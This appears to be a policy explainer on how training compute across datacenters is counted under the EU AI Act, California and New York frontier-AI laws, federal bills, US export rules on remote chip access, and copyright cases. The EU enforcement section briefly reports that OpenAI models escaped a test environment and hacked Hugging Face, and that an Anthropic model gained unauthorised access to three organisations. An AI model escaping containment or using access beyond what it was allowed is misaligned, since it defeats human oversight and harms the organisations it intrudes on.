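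When a consortium has its members develop a model and then releases it, the Commission decides case by case who counts as the provider. It is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself. The provider has to report the total computing used by all the members, so the consortium needs reliable records from every site.

This approach suits projects with an identifiable organiser, such as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1. The guidelines have no example of a fully decentralised project. Whoever uploads the finished model might be the provider, but only if they also developed it or had it developed.

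Sometimes a company continues training a model that another company has finished. The Commission treats the second company as the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Suppose the first company used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second adds 4 × 10^24, or half as much. The second company becomes a provider. Because it started from existing weights, it must also count the compute used to produce them, which brings its total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

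If the second company does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the first one used, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. If the original model has systemic risk, that figure is 10^25 FLOP, so the second company becomes a provider after adding about a third of that, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

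The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, so a developer with sites in three EU countries does not face three national regulators with different ways of counting. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to talk with providers before using its formal powers. The procedure for testing models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

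The Commission first used its new powers that month, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. It has since concentrated on two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

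In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could clarify how far the Act applies to a company's internal work. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing, and according to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face hack, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

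None of the reported cases concerns how a developer counted its computing. The Commission depends largely on the providers' own figures, and testing a finished model doesn't reveal how many operations went into it. Checking the total for a run in several countries would require records from every site. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify claims about computing. The AI Office had about 140 staff in June, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

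### Pressure to raise the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

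The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

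The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. While the proposal was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

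As of December 2026, the threshold appears unchanged, and the European Commission does not appear to have replaced its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities and says its approach may change. It drew on advice about classifying models from experts convened by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre.

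A higher threshold would exempt some smaller runs without changing how providers add up computing across their sites. If it were 10^26 FLOP, the three-country model would fall well below it, while a model trained with as much computing as Grok 4 would still use five times that amount.

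## California, New York and the bills before Congress: rules for the developer

California and New York have passed laws for companies that train very large AI models. Like the EU's AI Act, both laws count the total computing used to train a model and set no threshold for a datacenter or cluster.

### Who the two laws cover

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the largest models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has four definitions that build on one another:

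- A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learned from a broad set of data and can adapt to many tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

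New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses almost the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The original definitions also required computing costs of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

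For a training run split across datacenters, the New York and California laws differ mainly in their link to the state. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), limits New York's law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The definitions in California's SB 53 mention no link to California.

Both laws require frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York also requires them to file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

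### What counts towards 10^26 operations

Both states count the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that does its reinforcement learning at a second site must therefore add that computing to the total. This probably includes the chips that only generate attempts, since that is part of reinforcement learning. The state laws do not mention computing used to produce synthetic data for the initial training, so it is less clear whether they count it. The European Commission's guidelines count it if the data is not public.

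It also matters who used the computing. Suppose a company takes a model that somebody else trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the company itself used only 2 × 10^25 operations, so it would probably not be a frontier developer.

A training run shared by several independent companies is harder to classify for the same reason. New York's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat the partners as one developer. California's SB 53 does not define "person", which leaves more for a court to decide.

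### One run in Wisconsin and Georgia

Suppose a California company with $2 billion in revenue rents chips at two linked sites, as a customer of Microsoft's Fairwater datacenters might. It does the initial training at both sites and the reinforcement learning in Georgia.

| | Wisconsin | Georgia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
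| All training | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The total computing reaches 10^26 operations, although neither the initial training nor the work at either site does so alone. The company is therefore a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. If it planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer when it began training, because the definition includes computing that a developer intends to use.

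The RAISE Act covers a company only if it also develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York. Offering the model to customers there would be enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, but the statute is broader and could also cover a company that did part of the development in a New York office.

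The result would be the same if the company moved all the work to Georgia or divided it among ten states. A site in New York might bring a model under the RAISE Act even if the company never offered it there, because part of its development would have taken place in the state. But keeping the chips out of New York does not exempt a model that the company deploys there.

Microsoft would not become a frontier developer by renting out the chips. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company that only hosts other developers' models falls outside the definition. Microsoft could still come under both laws for models it trains itself.

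### Can a state regulate training in other states?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this also limits what states can do, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause.

The most relevant recent Supreme Court case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which farming groups challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, wherever the farms are. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. The groups argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Court rejected such a broad rule and let the law stand.

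Three limits on state laws remain. A state usually cannot favour its own businesses over those of other states. Under a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, courts can still strike down a law that treats both equally if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A state also has little power to regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state.

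An opponent of the AI laws could argue that training is harder to adapt to state rules than farming. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but a training run produces one model, which the developer cannot train differently for each state. If states set conflicting rules for training, no single run could satisfy them all.

This argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require documents and reports, than it would be against a state law that restricted training methods. The company in the example can publish its framework and report incidents without changing anything in Wisconsin or Georgia. The laws affect the two sites only through the company's own promises. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased model parameters, and the developer must follow what it wrote. In a data-parallel run, both sites hold a full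 copy of those parameters.

In their findings, both legislatures also justified requiring disclosure by citing possible catastrophic risks from advanced AI and a lack of voluntary publication consistent enough to protect the public. A state defending its law could add that it applies the same duties to local and out-of-state companies, and that a dangerous model can harm its residents wherever it was trained.

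New York's law is less open to challenge over its territorial reach because it requires a link to the state. SB 53 leaves that requirement to California's courts, which generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct entirely outside California. This hardly matters for a company based in California, but it could for a developer based elsewhere that used its model only internally and had no Californian staff or customers.

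New York's position on equal treatment is weaker in one respect, because the RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" but not elsewhere. An opponent could call this favouritism, though few universities could afford a run of 10^26 operations. If a court struck out the exemption, the act's severability clause is meant to preserve the rest of the law.

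### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, the state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to tie broadband funding to a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

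In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one possible ground. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said in April 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot strike down a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court. The White House has also asked Congress to override state laws, including those that regulate AI development.

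The most direct attempt to override state AI laws came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace existing state laws on frontier developers.

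The draft's preemption of state law drew opposition even from people who liked the rest of the bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, argued in a report carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

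Later proposals gradually retreated from this position. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state laws.

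By December, the three main proposals left stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

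A federal law that leaves state laws in place would not necessarily protect them from a commerce clause challenge. Congress can authorise states to burden interstate commerce, but courts expect it to do so very clearly. A clause saying only that the federal law does not replace state laws might not be enough.

### What would trigger the three federal proposals

The three proposals are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. A new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

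The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows most clearly how a federal trigger could work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as the states, more than 10^26 operations, and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of their affiliates:

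| Category | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large ones would also need an assessment by a government-licensed organisation. The bill's spending test resembles the trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but the bill also keeps a computing threshold. Training costs at all of a company's sites and cloud providers would count towards the same total.

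The bill's definitions require only that the developer operate "in interstate or foreign commerce", regardless of the size of its clusters or the number of its sites. The company training in Wisconsin and Georgia would meet this requirement. A developer that trained its models abroad could still meet it by doing business across state or national borders. A federal law would also avoid the constitutional dispute over the state laws, because Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce.

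The July bill allowed the regulator to raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider how easily outsiders can verify whether a developer falls within them.

Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The short comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no facility-based threshold in any of the proposals, but it also leaves out the computing thresholds, so the proposals may still contain provisions on clusters or foreign training.

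The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Since the approval concerns a model's release, a model trained at two sites would presumably need only one approval.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate models earlier, with government evaluators working inside AI companies and testing models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input. If the Center limited it for a particular model, it would have to decide, as the European Commission has, which computing at which sites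 belongs to that model. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

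## US export rules for datacenters that serve Chinese companies

A US state or federal agency can deal directly with a developer in California, but it is much harder for the government to track a Chinese developer that trains its models on American chips in a third country. Chinese companies have rented NVIDIA chips in datacenters outside China. The older US export rules did not stop them because those rules controlled where chips went and who received them, not who used them over a network.

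A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in overseas datacenters that supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

### Why the older rules missed rented chips

The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to exports to China and other highly controlled countries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A Chinese company could still buy chips for a datacenter outside those countries.

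In November 2023, the US government extended the licence requirement to chips going to any company that has its headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* gives the example of a Chinese cloud company operating in another country. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to issue guidance confirming that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) cited a claim that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had by then acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips.

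The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through a cloud service was not subject to the export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that a datacenter could therefore give remote access to customers in countries to which shipping the same chips required a licence. For example, a Singaporean company could buy NVIDIA chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

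*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed International, which has an office in Singapore, as one company suspected of selling such access.

The government had already shown some concern about remote users in January 2026, when it set conditions for licensing certain chip sales to China itself (Federal Register, 2026). The conditions require buyers to screen their customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. They also limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments for use in the United States.

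### What needs a licence

The main provision of the new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so knows that they will go to a datacenter that gives "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence.

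Whoever sends, owns or operates the chips must get the licence, not the Chinese developer. If a datacenter buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Datacenters that were already doing this before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, do not need a licence because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. Sellers and datacenters have to investigate who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly.

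BIS wants to control computing power that Chinese companies could use to train or run advanced models, so a datacenter cannot avoid the licence requirement by showing that its customer only runs a finished model.

A second provision applies by country, regardless of who the customers are. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a datacenter in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Both would need a licence to supply significant computing power to a Chinese developer.

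### How much computing power is significant

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an NVIDIA H100 at 16-bit precision, this gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

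so about 760 of these chips reach the threshold. The cluster threshold in Biden's executive order was equivalent to about 100,000.

TPP also removes much of the order's uncertainty about numerical precision. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, because at 8 bits it performs twice as many operations per second, each with half as many bits.

Like the order's cluster test, the new threshold measures computing speed, not the total computation used to train a model. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore exceed the US threshold while training a fairly small model, or without training anything.

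### Adding up customers and sites

The threshold applies to the computing power that a datacenter supplies to the companies concerned, not to its total size. It also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities whose network connections let them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate "as a unified whole".

Under Biden's order, two campuses training one model counted as two clusters, but the new rule lets BIS add them together. The table shows four arrangements, each involving 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP.

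| Chips that Chinese companies use | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|
| One company uses 1,000 at one datacenter | Yes |
| One company uses 500 at each of two linked datacenters | Yes |
| Two unrelated companies use 500 each at one datacenter | Probably, but BIS's explanation is ambiguous |
| One company uses 500 at each of two datacenters with different owners | Only if the datacenters count as linked |

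BIS's introduction to the rule makes the third case ambiguous. One passage refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Others refer to "companies", which suggests one count for all of them. Morrison Foerster uses the plural throughout, and an "aggregate" threshold fits a single count better.

The fourth case is harder because the definition of linked datacenters, as Morrison Foerster describes it, sets no maximum distance or minimum link speed. The links between the four regions in Google's run were too slow to make them one cluster under the 2024 reporting proposal. But the regions could well count as linked under the new definition, since they shared one job and held copies of the same model.

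But Google owned all of those datacenters. A customer's software can also connect two datacenters whose owners have no dealings with each other, and it is unclear whether that would make them a "unified whole". The owners might not know about each other's part in the training run, and the licence requirement depends on what a party knows. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues that companies should consider commenting on.

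The rule is based on how much computing power Chinese companies can use at one time. A licence application therefore might not show how many operations went into a model or what share of the training took place in China, and anyone who wants to know how large a run was would still need other records.

### How US law reaches a datacenter in Malaysia

The United States has no general authority over a Malaysian company that rents computers to a Chinese one, but it claims jurisdiction over the American chips in those computers. US export rules continue to apply to American goods after they leave the country, including when somebody resells them or uses them differently abroad.

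NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States but has them made mainly in Taiwan. US export controls cover foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster says that BIS has kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips.

The chips still need a licence when they are built into a foreign server. US export rules normally do not cover a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value comes from controlled American parts, but BIS has removed that allowance for anyone who knows that the chips are going to the kind of datacenter that needs a licence. The requirement also applies to a company that bought the chips second-hand.

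Unlike the EU's approach, which depends on whether a developer offers its model in Europe, the US rule can apply to a model that nobody offers in the United States. But BIS describes the rule as one for overseas datacenters, and it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because no chip leaves the country. The customer-identification rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have required US cloud companies to report some of those rentals.

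BIS cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian datacenter without cooperation from somebody there, so its main leverage is the supply of future chips. A datacenter that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence after the deadline would "face future export restrictions", and few operators could easily replace NVIDIA's products.

BIS also puts pressure on host countries. It says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible consequences:

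- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for its purchases of advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- export bans on the people and companies involved

The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the group of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Although a host government cannot waive the American licence requirement, it can police its own datacenters and use its enforcement record to negotiate better terms. The United States offers such terms to some countries, as the title of the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows. A government could also forbid local companies to obey the US rule, as the EU has done with some American sanctions, but a datacenter that followed such an order would risk losing its chip supply.

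### The Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration had tried a broader approach, the Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced on 13 January 2025. The rule covered both chips and model weights, the parameters of a trained model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries. This would have included foreign-made chips covered by the direct product rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

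The control on weights applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) says that exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence.

This could have made it very awkward to split a training run across borders. Once a data-parallel run between the United States and another country passed 10^26 operations, sending updated weights to the foreign site might have required a licence, unless one of the rule's exceptions applied. It would have been unclear whether sending only gradients counted as sending weights, since the foreign site could use the gradients to keep its own copy of the weights up to date.

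The control never had a practical effect. Industry and allied governments protested the Diffusion Rule, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips reached Malaysia, and if a Chinese developer trained a large enough model there, the rule might also have applied to the weights. The new rule's restrictions depend on who uses the chips. If BIS licenses the datacenter, no US control specific to model weights now prevents the developer from sending the trained model to China.

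### China's draft controls

China has proposed its own controls on AI exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but does not cover giving foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface.

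The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance while the list is still a draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

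Suppose a Chinese developer splits a training run between its own datacenter near Beijing and 3,000 H100s that it rents from a Malaysian company. The two sites use data parallelism, so each holds a complete copy of the model.

The Malaysian chips have a combined TPP of about 47 million, almost four times the US threshold, so the Malaysian company would need a US licence to supply that much computing power to a Chinese customer. It would need a US licence to bring new advanced chips into Malaysia in any case.

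China's draft could apply to the same run because the developer sends a copy of the model from Beijing to Malaysia. If the model or the technology for connecting the clusters is on the list, the developer may have to register the export now and obtain a licence later. It is less certain whether holding a copy abroad for training counts as "deploying" the model there.

If the developer trained only in Malaysia, the US requirement would be the same. The Chinese controls might still apply if its engineers sent restricted software or designs from China, but no finished model would have to leave China. Training only in China would avoid the US rule on overseas datacenters, though the developer would still need chips it could lawfully obtain there.

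Neither government's permission replaces the other's. Even if the US licensed the Malaysian datacenter, China could still stop the developer from sending its model there, and the US could likewise refuse the license if China approved the transfer. If the developer then offered the model in Europe, the EU would count the computing done at both sites.

### Expected effects and objections

The rule has already affected the cloud business, although most of the evidence so far comes from one firm, SemiAnalysis. It has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that has fallen through or been delayed since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's research. Some of those deals may have had other problems.

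SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move their training to China and run the finished models overseas. Fewer training runs would then cross borders. But large overseas deployments would still need licences, because the rule also covers computing power used to run models.

Moving training back to China requires enough chips there. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached the country, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the power capacity for computing at Microsoft's Atlanta site. A rule about overseas datacenters does little to restrict those chips, but they may not be enough for every Chinese developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to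 a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Industry lawyers have questioned both the rule's thresholds and its treatment of past arrangements. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if BIS now treats those arrangements as violations. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed licences to receive the same chips abroad. That is a reasonable argument about the rule's purpose, but Wiley's account of the earlier opinions shows that BIS has also narrowed its longstanding position on cloud computing.

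The way the government wrote the rule also drew criticism. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The government's main argument for the rules is that remote access would otherwise let companies get around the limits on chip exports. BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models for weapons development, cyberattacks or disinformation. It also says it wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes. The exemptions for recommender systems and US-owned datacenters protect some of that trade.

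On 17 November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before datacenters with existing Chinese customers must have licences.

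## Copyright courts and the country where a model was trained

US export rules apply to American chips wherever they go, but a country's copyright law generally applies only to copying within its borders. A developer training a model copies works when it downloads them, stores them and loads them into the memory of its chips. If it does all this in Virginia, a court in London or Budapest may have no local copying to judge.

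### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* lists claims for primary and secondary copyright infringement, among others. The primary infringement claim was that Stability had copied Getty's pictures in the UK to train the model. Secondary infringement covers dealing in copies that someone else made, such as by importing them.

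Stability asked the High Court to throw out the training claim early, arguing that it had trained the model abroad. In December 2023, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused. She thought the company's evidence strongly supported its position, but she let Getty investigate further because enough questions remained unanswered.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training or development in the UK and abandoned its claim over training. Its database rights claim against Stability depended on the same acts, so that claim ended too. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the judge later had wording added to her order clarifying that she had not ruled on primary infringement. The case therefore does not establish whether training in the UK is lawful.

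The best public evidence of where the computing ran comes from the developers. The model card for the first version of Stable Diffusion lists 150,000 hours of GPU time in Amazon's cloud and gives the region as "US-east". The developers included the location to estimate carbon emissions. The entry covers training, but not where anyone downloaded or prepared the pictures.

Getty's remaining claim concerned importation. UK law prohibits importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if the person doing so knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An imported article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the court therefore had to imagine that Stability had made Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK, so it did not matter where the training took place.

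In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), delivered on 4 November, the judge held that an "article" can be intangible, so the law could apply to a downloaded model. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not contain or store Getty's pictures, as Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) summarises. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim over images that the model produced for users in the UK, and the place of training was irrelevant to that claim too.

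The judge gave Getty permission to appeal against her ruling on secondary infringement, saying the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). According to *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, Getty argues that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if the model contains no pictures.

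Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Getty wins, training abroad will give developers much less protection when they distribute a model's weights in the UK. Developers might still avoid liability for a chatbot that runs entirely on foreign servers, because nobody brings the weights into the country.

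### GEMA v OpenAI

A regional court in Munich reached a different conclusion about what a model contains on 11 November 2025, a week after the English judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It focused its case on the finished models and their answers. ChatGPT returned recognisable lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court thought the texts were too long and distinctive for this to be a coincidence.

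The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics. Spreading the words across a very large number of parameters did not matter, because a user could still recover them. EU law defines reproduction broadly, to include copying "by any means and in any form".

The court also rejected OpenAI's main defence, the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works for automated analysis. In the court's view, the exception can cover copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not lyrics that remain in the model afterwards. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the model's answers.

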